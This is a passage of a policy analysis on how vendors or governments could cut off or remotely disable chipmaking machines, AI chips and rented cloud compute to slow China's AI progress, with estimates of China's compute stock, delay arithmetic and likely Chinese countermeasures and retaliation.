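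ASML could probably survive losing its Chinese service contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, it sold €11.7 billion worth of machines and services and made a net profit of €5 billion, and AI companies' demand for chips was still rising. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that restrictions would push Chinese companies to build rival machines faster. He has an interest in making that argument, but a competitor that later sold outside China would cost ASML more than losing a few years of Chinese service contracts.

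Nvidia has less Chinese revenue to protect. It has told investors to expect none, though Faisal reports that it still made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

#### Contracts and lawsuits

A vendor that stopped servicing a machine could face claims for breach of contract. Many contracts excuse a company when a government prevents it from performing, but a Chinese court might not accept an American order as an excuse. Since 2021, Chinese law has let companies sue those that carry out discriminatory foreign measures against them. IO+ reports that China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML has staff and property in China that a court could act against, and China could also retaliate in other ways.

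Deliberately disabling a machine would be legally riskier than leaving it unserviced. American law makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and it covers some computers abroad. European countries have similar laws. A contract that gave the vendor a right to stop the machine might remove this risk, but few customers would sign one willingly. A careful general counsel would therefore demand a written order from a government with clear authority before the vendor sent a stop command. The counsel might also ask for protection against lawsuits, and either request could take longer than sending the command.

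#### Customers who were not the target

About four fifths of ASML's expected sales come from outside China, mostly from chipmakers that would be watching how it treated its Chinese customers. No other company makes EUV machines, so these chipmakers could not switch suppliers, but they could restrict ASML's remote access, train more of their own technicians and insist on holding more spare parts. Each of these steps would also weaken ASML's control over machines in Taiwan.

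Nvidia's customers have more choice, since Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and AMD sells an alternative. Governments buying chips for national projects might prefer any supplier that had never disabled a customer's chips. A company that withdraws service under a public law can at least tell these customers that it had no choice and that the law names the targets. Using a hidden shut-off would reveal to every customer that the company had one.

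### How much warning the target would get

If the president signs the defence bill on 20 December 2026 with the 150-day deadline intact, American controls on Dutch and Japanese servicing would be due by 19 May 2027, or by 17 August if the original 90-day extension also survives. Even the earlier date is more than 13 months after Baumgartner introduced the bill. Chinese fab managers could have read the proposed servicing ban in April 2026 and started ordering spare parts then. The drafters knew this, since officials who want to extend the deadline must certify that an extension is worthwhile despite the risk of stockpiling.

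Getting allies' consent adds delay because each government must hold its own discussions, often in front of its parliament and press. The Dutch minister publicly explained his fallback plans before Congress had voted.

BIS can move much faster by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which notifies it that it now needs a licence for a particular product or customer. BIS can do this without publishing a rule or taking comments. Nvidia received one about the H20 on 9 April 2025 and told investors six days later. In November 2024 a similar letter led TSMC to suspend shipments of some advanced AI chips to Chinese customers within days. The substitute version of the MATCH Act would also have BIS send such letters to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers, but only after the deadline had passed.

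These letters did not stay secret for long, because listed companies have to tell investors about serious losses of business, and customers notice when deliveries stop. But a few days of secrecy is enough to prevent a customer from stockpiling parts, and a remote shut-off would need only hours. An order to Nvidia would be the easiest to keep secret because it would involve one government and one company, but Nvidia has no publicly known way to stop the chips it has sold. ASML is more likely to have the means, at least for EUV machines, but a secret American order to a Dutch company would be hard to keep from the Dutch government. If ASML refused to act without Dutch approval, Washington would have to tell the Dutch government or rely on what it controls directly, such as ASML's American employees and the lasers its subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

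The softer servicing rule in the December version might make a later cut-off faster. An outright ban would no longer surprise Chinese fabs, because Congress has already announced it. If ASML needed American permission to keep servicing machines, its engineers would stay in the fabs, and Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to replace them. Washington could then withdraw the permission in a crisis with a single letter, without a new law or another 150-day wait. The Dutch government would still object, but the law would already allow Washington to act without Dutch consent.

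## How long a shutdown would take to reduce a rival's computing power

A letter could withdraw ASML's permission to service its machines in China within a day, but no AI chip would immediately stop working. China's computing power would keep growing for months, and then grow more slowly than planned. The delay depends on which supply of chips the shutdown affects, how fast the rival was adding chips, and how many were already on their way to a data centre.

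### What each switch reaches

| Switch | Supply it reaches | First effect on a rival's running AI chips | Who else loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV shut-off in Taiwan | TSMC's new chips, including nearly all those American companies use | About 7 months | The United States, more than China |
| DUV service withdrawal | New dies from SMIC for Huawei, and new memory from CXMT | About 7 months after machines start to fail | ASML, and buyers of Chinese phone and car chips |
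| Licences on AI chips | Imported Nvidia chips, if they had such a design | Days to weeks | Every owner of a licensed chip, if renewals fail |
| Closing cloud accounts | Chips rented abroad | Minutes to days | The cloud companies |
| Withdrawing design software | Chips nobody has designed yet | Two years or more | The software vendors |

Withdrawing service from DUV lithography machines is the only one of these measures that would affect the chips China makes for itself, and it would affect memory as well as processors. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's output in 2026. Losing a tenth of SMIC's lithography machines might therefore not reduce Huawei's AI chip output at all. The same loss at the memory maker CXMT would reduce that output sooner, unless CXMT moved production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory.

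Withdrawing design software can only deny Huawei better chip designs. It doesn't reduce the number of chips a fab makes, because SMIC can keep making Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, so a perfect cut-off could deny it at most a fourfold gain per chip by late 2028. The actual loss would be much smaller, because Huawei has already worked for years without legal access to the American tools.

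### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips China has bought, smuggled, made and rented, and arrives at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly as of the end of 2025. (An H100 equivalent is a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by an H100's.)

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of total | What could stop these chips |
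|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% | Nothing a foreign vendor controls |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% | Licences, if the chips had required them |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% | Licences, if the chips had required them |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% | The data centre's owner |

Legal imports are the easiest to count, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. About half of the legally imported computing power comes from H20s. Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the domestic total, and Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and others account for the rest. The common unit overstates the usefulness of Huawei's chips, whose software is less mature than Nvidia's. It understates that of the H20, which has fast memory and runs trained models better than its arithmetic speed suggests.

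Estimates of chip smuggling depend on how much of the trade investigators miss. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) draws on indictments and press reports, which together allege that smugglers diverted nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It assumes that such cases reveal about a quarter of the trade, and makes a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 660,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is higher than ChinaTalk's figure mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, which are faster.

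The figure for rented chips is the least certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a possible range of 670,000 H100 equivalents, based on rentals reported by journalists and companies, to 9 million, the entire commercial market. King expects the true figure to be near the low end because nothing reported so far comes close to the high end.

A few cross-checks suggest the total is about right. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on how much computing China's AI companies need, also came to 2.8 million, though it involved more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, including the chips China makes. ChinaTalk's three sources of computing power inside China add up to a similar share, at 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counts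 worldwide.

The mix has shifted towards domestic chips since then. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. TrendForce (2026) expected domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's market for high-end AI chips this year, and in August still considered shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China highly uncertain. If this continues, any disabling mechanism Nvidia could build into its chips will affect a shrinking share of the stock inside China.

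### The arithmetic of stopping new chips

Suppose that a rival's installed stock doubles every D months, and that a chip takes L months to get from its last exposure in a lithography machine to a running server. If production stops today, finished dies keep arriving for L months. The stock grows as planned until then and stays level afterwards. After t months, where t is greater than L, the rival has the following share of the stock it would otherwise have had:

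share = 2^(−(t − L)/D)

If D is 10 and L is 5, the share is 93% after 6 months and 50% after 15. The rival loses no chips in this calculation. It has half as many as it had planned because the plan involved so much growth. (A few chips would also fail each year without replacement, which the formula ignores.)

Both values are assumptions, and newer estimates change them somewhat. A stock that grows by a factor of g each year has a doubling time of

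D = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A doubling time of 10 months matches growth of 2.3 times a year, the rate Epoch AI found for Nvidia's chips since 2019. Across all makers, the stock about tripled in 2025, which gives a doubling time of 7.6 months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* has the latest figure, from October 2026, which is that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. If sales grow steadily at that rate, the stock eventually does too, and the doubling time, D, is about 9 months.

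China's own production needs a separate estimate. If Chinese-made chips amounted to 904,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 and Huawei added 880,000 in 2026, that stock roughly doubled in a year, so D is about 12 months. Including other Chinese makers' output would shorten D a little, but it could lengthen in 2027 because Huawei's 2026 output included chips made with foreign memory that the company can't easily buy again.

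The value of L is less certain. Epoch AI puts the time between fabricating a logic die and shipping the finished chip at 16 weeks. Installation then takes "weeks or months" according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, while King allows three to six months for testing and commissioning. Adding King's range to the 16 weeks gives a total of about 7 to 10 months. These figures come from TSMC's and Nvidia's supply chain, and Huawei's may be slower. Wafers that are only partly printed when the machines stop don't add to L, because nobody can finish them.

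| Case | D | L | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months | Halved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10 | 5 | 93% | 62% | 41% | 27% | 15 months |
| World growth rate, all production stops | 9 | 7 | 100% | 68% | 43% | 27% | 16 months |
| Chinese-made chips, all production stops | 12 | 7 | 100% | 75% | 53% | 37% | 19 months |
| Chinese-made chips, stockpile for 6 more months | 12 | 13 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% | 25 months |
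| Chinese-made chips, stockpile for 12 more months | 12 | 19 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 31 months |
| Chinese-made chips, machines fail gradually | 12 | 7 | 100% | 95% | 82% | 67% | 31 months |

The last row is closest to an actual withdrawal of service. It assumes that planned output falls in proportion to the number of working machines and, as in the earlier illustration, that machines last 12 months on average and nobody has spare parts. Even then, the stock of Chinese-made chips takes more than two and a half years to fall to half its planned size, and spare parts would lengthen that time.

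The effect on all the computing power China can use is smaller still. Chinese-made chips provided about a third of it at the end of 2025. Halving that third while imports, smuggling and rentals grew as expected would leave China with about 84% of the computing power it had planned.

#### How stockpiles add to the delay

A stockpile of finished dies and memory lengthens L, because a factory can keep assembling chips after lithography has stopped. But a growing industry uses parts faster every month, so the stockpile runs out sooner than its size suggests. If output doubles every 12 months, parts equal to a year of today's output would sustain planned growth for only about nine months. To get six extra months, a company would need a little over seven months of today's output.

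Huawei has shown how long a stockpile can last. It built up large stores of foreign logic wafers and memory in 2024 and 2025, partly by smuggling. American controls on selling such memory to China took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung memory left over from that time, together with memory smuggled in 2025, could still support about 430,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026, more than a quarter of the year's units. It projects that the stockpile will run out during 2026, about two years after the controls took effect.

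The stockpile has to hold both logic dies and memory. As long as memory is scarcer, SMIC can build up a surplus of dies fairly cheaply. That surplus would protect Huawei if SMIC's machines failed, but it would do little if CXMT's memory-making machines failed at the same time.

### Switches on chips already running

A remote switch on installed chips would act faster than one on lithography machines, because its effect would not have to pass through the supply chain. If every Nvidia chip in China had needed a weekly licence, and each owner had held one spare licence, the last chip would have halted within two weeks of a decision to stop renewing them. On ChinaTalk's figures, China would have lost 32% of its computing power, or 16% if smuggled chips had avoided the requirement. Stopping every lithography machine in the world would take about a year to cause a 32% shortfall.

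Since no AI chip is known to need such a licence, the loss from this switch today would be zero.

Remotely disabling a third of a rival's chips would cut its computing power immediately, but if new supply kept doubling its stock every year, the rival would be back to its old level in about seven months. Stopping chip production would have no effect at first, but would then leave the rival further behind every month. A government with both abilities could cause an immediate drop and prevent the recovery.

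#### Rented chips

The chips that China rents abroad could be cut off sooner than the chips it owns, because the data centre's owner can already close the account, as Microsoft did to Nayara. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, this would remove 36% of the computing power available to China within days.

These rentals are legal, and some are large. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider, and about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, uses remotely. Chinese customers have reserved much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia on five- to seven-year contracts. A provider that closed an account early might owe damages, unless the contract allowed it or a government order excused it.

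China seems able to use this capacity for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending signals over long distances. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, and the developer in China only has to send instructions and collect results. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. Cutting off rentals might therefore hurt China's leading developers more than one would expect from the 36%.

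Some of the capacity would be harder to shut off. ChinaTalk's estimate includes clusters that Chinese companies have built for themselves in other countries. Where such a company owns the servers, no cloud provider can close its account, so Washington would have to persuade the host government to act or pressure whoever supplies the building and its power.

Tan points out that the United States could use cloud restrictions quickly if Chinese AI became more threatening, but only once. Chinese companies would not depend on American chips abroad again, and foreign data centres might start to prefer Chinese hardware. Restrictions would also end a possible source of intelligence, since cloud companies can technically see what their customers run. These are reasons to save the measure for an emergency. But the licensing rules on remote access that took effect in November 2026 have already put part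 of it in place, and will probably reduce how much computing power China rents before any emergency.

### Harm to the initiator's own supply

Shutting off TSMC's EUV machines would be a poor way to slow a Chinese AI project in peacetime, because the United States, the country most likely to want a shut-off, also has the most to lose from one. Lawfare reports that virtually all of the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and Domino Theory says much the same about the chips American companies need. A shut-off limited to Taiwan would spare the Nvidia dies that TSMC now makes in Arizona, but there are not nearly enough of these to replace Taiwan's output.

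By the formula above, with D at 9 months and L at 7 months, American AI companies would have about 68% of their planned computing power one year after such a shut-off and 27% after two. SMIC would still be making chips for Huawei, whose expected output in 2026 would increase the stock of computing power in China by roughly half. Since 2022, about seven times as much computing power has gone to the United States as to China. If the American stock stopped growing and the Chinese stock kept growing by half each year, that seven-to-one lead would fall below five to one after one year and to about three to one after two. Huawei might not manage that rate without its foreign parts, but the lead would still shrink if the Chinese stock grew more slowly.

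If Chinese troops seized the fabs, or a blockade stopped their exports, American companies would lose those chips whether or not anyone disabled the machines. Disabling them would then do little further harm to the United States and would prevent China from using the fabs. Bloomberg described this situation in 2024, and it is the only one in which an EUV shut-off makes sense.

Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It reached that figure by tracing chips of all kinds through each country's economy, from cars to electronics. The figure suggests that losing Taiwan's fabs would do more damage to Chinese industry as a whole, even if the United States lost more AI chips.

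Withdrawing service from Chinese fabs has no comparable effect on American AI companies, because they don't buy chips from SMIC.

### Compared with the pace of AI progress

A seven-month delay, though short for a trade measure, is long in AI because models are improving so quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest measurements from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

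If that rate held, time horizons would almost quadruple, from 27 hours to about 104, in the 7 months before a stop to chip production had any effect. They would grow roughly 39-fold, to more than 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, in the 19 months it would take to halve the planned stock of Chinese-made chips. A two-week wait for licences to run out is about an eighth of the doubling time.

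The doubling time is the more reliable part of this comparison. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The time horizons were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. A 10% change in the doubling time would put growth over 19 months between 28-fold and 58-fold. Assuming that the trend continues for that long adds more uncertainty than either of these errors.

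These figures describe the best public models, which are mostly American, and a rival with fewer chips would presumably progress more slowly. The formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. After t months, the rival has the stock it would have had in month L, so its hardware is t − L months behind schedule. With L at 7, it would be 5 months behind one year after production stopped. At METR's rate, horizons grow about 2.6-fold in that time. That figure probably overstates the setback in capability, because the rival's researchers would keep finding better methods for the chips they had.

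AI systems may also do more of that research themselves. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the American company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing research probably explains most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

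A rival at that stage could keep improving its models on a stock of chips that had stopped growing. The 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China at the end of 2025 were nearly three times what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time, but they were spread over many companies. A government that gave a large part of them to one project could increase that project's computing power even while the national total stayed the same.

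## How rivals prepare for a shutdown and answer one

China has had reason to prepare for a shutdown since at least July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20. Later that year, officials discouraged large Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia's advanced chips, citing security. Beijing also restricted which chips some data centres could install and which machines new fabs could buy. It published neither rule, but Reuters reported both, citing anonymous sources.

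### Chinese limits on buying American chips

Reuters first reported the data centre rule in November 2025, in a story carried by Free Malaysia Today as *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). New data centres that had received any state money could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. At least one private developer in the north-west had to suspend a planned data centre that would have used Nvidia chips before construction began.

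Reuters' sources did not know whether the rule applied nationwide. If it did, it would cover a large part of the industry, because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists the ban as in force with no end date, but the entry dates from the same month as the Reuters report.

American policy changed a month later, in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. But Beijing held the chips back, and by May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China. In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number if they explained how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s,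 Information says* (2026). The total might be under 200,000.

Beijing had worried that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry, and had also cited cybersecurity. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought the permission to buy them was meant to ease a shortage of training chips temporarily, without giving up the goal of self-sufficiency. Officials wanted companies to run their trained models on Chinese processors.

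In November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each. The chips in Hong Kong would add a third to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China at the end of 2025.

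That number comes from two anonymous people and may be too high. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, brought in $2.4 billion from China in its third quarter. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips. But even 200,000 would be a lot to turn away during a shortage. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in China had tripled in a year.

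Nvidia has since stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, but the separation is far from complete. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product allowed under American rules, at list prices totalling over $35 billion. Beijing's reported rules mostly cover new purchases and new projects, so the Nvidia clusters that Chinese companies already run would stay as exposed as before.

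### The equipment rule for new fabs

Chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a fab in China must show through their procurement tenders that at least half the equipment will be Chinese. Daily Sabah's *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), another Reuters story, attributes this to three people familiar with the matter. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese suppliers don't yet make all the equipment they need. One source said the eventual aim was 100%.

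The exception for advanced lines matters because AI chips come from those lines. The rule mainly pushes older and simpler fabs towards Chinese machines, even where foreign ones are still available. That gives Chinese toolmakers income and practice they can use on harder problems. By the end of 2025, Naura, the largest of them, had its etching machines working on 14-nanometre production and was testing them on a seven-nanometre line at SMIC.

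Chinese machines made up about 35% of the equipment installed at fabs in China in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier (Wang, 2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). Measured by sales, their share was only about 23% (이, 2026, *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*, in the Korean newspaper ETNews). The gap suggests that fabs still buy their most expensive machines abroad.

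The memory maker YMTC plans to go further. Chinese suppliers may provide as much as 70% of the equipment in its fourth factory, Wang (2026) reports in *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab*. YMTC has been on the American Entity List since 2022, so it has more reason than most to avoid American machines. But its advanced flash memory still depends on some foreign equipment, according to Li (2026) in *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools*. A fab with 70% domestic equipment can still stop if any of the remaining 30% performs a step that no Chinese machine can do.

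China's ability to replace foreign suppliers varies widely from one layer of the supply chain to another.

| Layer | Chinese supply in late 2026 | What China still gets from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei and others make most new high-end chips sold in China | Faster training chips and Nvidia's more mature software |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT is building up production | Memory from earlier purchases and smuggling, now running out |
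| Design software | Tools for older and simpler chips, and growing sets of linked tools | Complete tools for the most advanced chips |
| Etching, deposition and cleaning machines | At or near the standard for advanced chips | Machines for some of the hardest steps |
| Immersion DUV machines | First deliveries expected in 2026 | Nearly all machines in use, and good lenses |
| EUV machines | A prototype that has made no working chips | ASML parts for the prototype |

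Chinese toolmakers have record orders that run into 2027, but trouble getting components could delay deliveries, according to Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*. There are also too many toolmakers. An industry official quoted in Yicai Global's *China’s Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* counts dozens of firms making key equipment, with no major differences between their products. This duplication gives a country facing a cut-off several suppliers for each ordinary machine, but it also leaves fewer engineers to work together on lithography, the hardest problem.

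### The Chinese EUV prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen (summarised in StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*). A team that included former ASML engineers had finished it early that year by reverse engineering ASML's designs, using some components from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip, and the optics remained a major difficulty. Huawei was coordinating the companies and institutes involved.

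The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028. People close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce's summary. Either date would be earlier than ASML's chief executive implied in April 2025, when he said China would need "many, many years".

Gilli and colleagues give reasons for caution about both dates. They accept that having an EUV machine, or parts of one, could help Chinese engineers understand individual components and some design choices, but they doubt that it could teach those engineers how to make thousands of interdependent processes work together. ASML and its suppliers learned this over many years of trial and error, and much of the knowledge lies in working relationships and maintenance experience that nobody can recover by taking a machine apart.

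The account of the prototype partly supports the argument that China could not extract the experience it needed from hardware. In Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, a source says the project would have been impossible without the knowledge of former ASML engineers, some of whom reportedly work under false names. This suggests the engineers mattered more than the parts. But it also weakens the argument, because China recruited some of that experience.

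Gilli and colleagues also set a demanding standard of operation at competitive performance and scale. A country that could buy no advanced chips might accept a slow machine that wasted most of its wafers. The machine's speed depends largely on the power of its light source.

In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports the company's claim that 90% of the parts are Chinese and puts mass production three to five years away. ASML's 2017 machine printed about 125 wafers an hour with roughly 250 watts. If speed fell in proportion to power, a 15-watt machine would print about 7.5 wafers an hour. In a year of nonstop operation, it could finish some 4,400 wafers of a chip that needed 15 EUV layers. Huawei's target for 2026 would take 160,000 wafers at ten good dies each. Better yields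 would narrow that gap, but a few of these machines could not supply a national AI industry.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, suspects that announcements like Langdao Silex's are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. State-funded projects also need to show results. These motives apply less to the Shenzhen prototype, which the government kept secret, so its 2028 target is more likely to be sincere. The target still looks optimistic, because ASML took many years to get from a machine that made light to one that a chipmaker could rely on.

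### Chinese DUV machines, spare parts and repairs

Domestic immersion DUV machines would protect China much sooner, because its fabs already know how to make AI chips with that technology. In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making them. The company plans about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with the first going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). China imported 95 DUV machines of all kinds in 2025.

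Twenty machines a year would not maintain the present fleet. Chiu says China's advanced chipmaking relies on 343 DUV machines, so each would have to last 17 years for that rate of production to sustain them. In the earlier illustration, where machines fail after a year on average and nobody has spares, the fleet would lose more machines in the first month than the Shanghai company plans to build in 2027.

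A few machines could matter a great deal to Huawei, however. If 90 immersion machines can print three million seven-nanometre wafers a year, in line with Fedasiuk and Torres's estimate, about five could print Huawei's 160,000. Machines stop for maintenance and the Chinese ones will probably be slower, so Huawei might need ten or 15.

Nobody outside the project has shown that the new machines can align layers well enough for seven-nanometre chips. Ahn remembers the excitement over an earlier Chinese machine using the same 193-nanometre light, but told Jo he had yet to hear of it being used in mass production. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese industry analyst who expects domestic lithography to become more competitive between 2028 and 2030, which would be too late for a ban that took effect in 2027.

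Chinese fabs still need parts for the foreign machines they have. In 2025, state-affiliated buyers placed a record 421 orders, worth about 850 million yuan, for Chinese lithography machines and parts, according to Daily Sabah. The average order was about two million yuan, or less than $300,000. An ASML immersion machine costs tens of millions of dollars, so nearly all of these orders must have been for parts or much simpler machines.

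Daily Sabah also reports that American rules stopped Chinese customers of Naura, a Chinese company, from getting service for their Lam Research equipment. Naura then developed new electrostatic chucks, the devices that hold a wafer in place during processing, to replace worn ones. ASML's Fouquet predicts this kind of takeover for his own machines, though a chuck is much easier to copy than a high-power laser or a lens.

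A sensible stockpile would therefore hold mostly lasers, optical modules and stage parts, and few of the parts that Chinese firms can already make. Building it openly could attract ASML's attention, because the company can see when a customer orders far more spares than its machines should need. Buying whole machines is less conspicuous and also provides parts, though it is an expensive way to get them. TrendForce reports that China's share of ASML's machine sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. That does not look like a rush to buy before the MATCH Act, but the share could have fallen because other countries bought more, and it excludes spare parts.

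### Disconnecting from the vendor

The easiest preparation is to disconnect machines from their vendors' networks, or at least to block incoming traffic. An operator can also test each update on an isolated machine with the clock set months ahead, which might expose a hidden shutdown date. Running part of the site offline for a few weeks would reveal any renewals that staff had overlooked. These steps cause some inconvenience and slow repairs. They would defeat most remote shut-offs, but not licence expiry or service withdrawal.

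### Rare earths and Nexperia

After a shutdown, a government can put pressure on the countries behind it. China's greatest leverage comes from rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. It issued licences slowly, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week because it lacked magnets. The shortage gave China the bargaining power that ended the American ban on chip-design software in July.

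Beijing announced much broader controls that October. They covered foreign goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value, an idea borrowed from American rules such as the Foreign Direct Product Rule. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making chips at 14 nanometres or below. The controls would have affected ASML directly, because its wafer stages move on motors with rare-earth magnets. China suspended the October controls for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of the month, but kept the April licensing requirements.

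The dispute over Nexperia took place in the same weeks. Nexperia makes simple chips that often cost a few cents each, and cars contain hundreds of them. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took power over the company's decisions, and four days later China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting. The company made many of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its finished chips in China, so the ban cut off most of its output. By 28 October Honda had halted a factory in Mexico. In November China began to allow exports for civilian use, and on the 19th the Dutch government suspended its order.

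Packaging is one of the least advanced steps in chipmaking, yet control over it gave China a strong position within a month. Other companies made similar chips, but carmakers need months to test a new part before using it. The Dutch decision followed the wider truce between Washington and Beijing, so the export ban alone may not have forced it. The ban also hurt Nexperia's Chinese operations by giving customers a reason to look for other suppliers.

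China can retaliate quickly, which is a serious problem for anyone planning to withdraw service from Chinese fabs. Carmakers hold small stocks of magnets and chips, and they began to stop work three to eight weeks after China imposed its controls. A halt to Chinese lithography would take about seven months to affect the number of AI chips running in China. American and European governments would therefore face idle factories at home well before their measure affected Chinese AI. The Dutch government, which might be considering countermeasures against Washington by then, would be under pressure from both Beijing and Washington. Governments could prepare by stockpiling magnets and cheap chips before they withdraw service.

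### Seizing parts and keeping staff

When a vendor withdraws from China, the government can retaliate against any property or staff still there. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, China can freeze or seize the property of people and organisations involved in foreign measures against it, refuse them visas and expel them. It can also bar individuals from leaving the country, and has done so to foreign businesspeople during disputes.

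Spare parts would be the most useful ASML property for Beijing to seize, because it could take whatever the company had stocked in China when a ban took effect. A careful vendor would run down those stocks beforehand, but the fabs would notice the delays and start hoarding parts. Service laptops, manuals and access keys would also be valuable. Beijing would have little need to detain ASML's engineers, since most are local and Chinese fabs could hire them.

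Russia did something similar with aircraft after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Western leasing companies cancelled their contracts for more than 400 planes in Russia, and Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts. Russia then passed a law that let its airlines register the planes as their own. The airlines kept most of them flying for years by taking parts from grounded planes and buying others through third countries. Parts for these planes are easier to find than parts for immersion machines because thousands of the same models fly elsewhere. But the case shows that a government will go to great lengths to keep valuable foreign equipment working, and that cancelling a contract does little to stop it once relations have broken down.

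### When a shutdown looks like an attack

Most governments would treat the withdrawal of engineers and parts as economic pressure, however hostile, but a command that halts machines in another country is closer to a cyberattack. States generally judge cyber operations by their effects, so stopping a fab or a training run would probably fall well short of the legal threshold for an armed attack. Stopping chips that also run hospitals or power grids might meet it if people died as a result.

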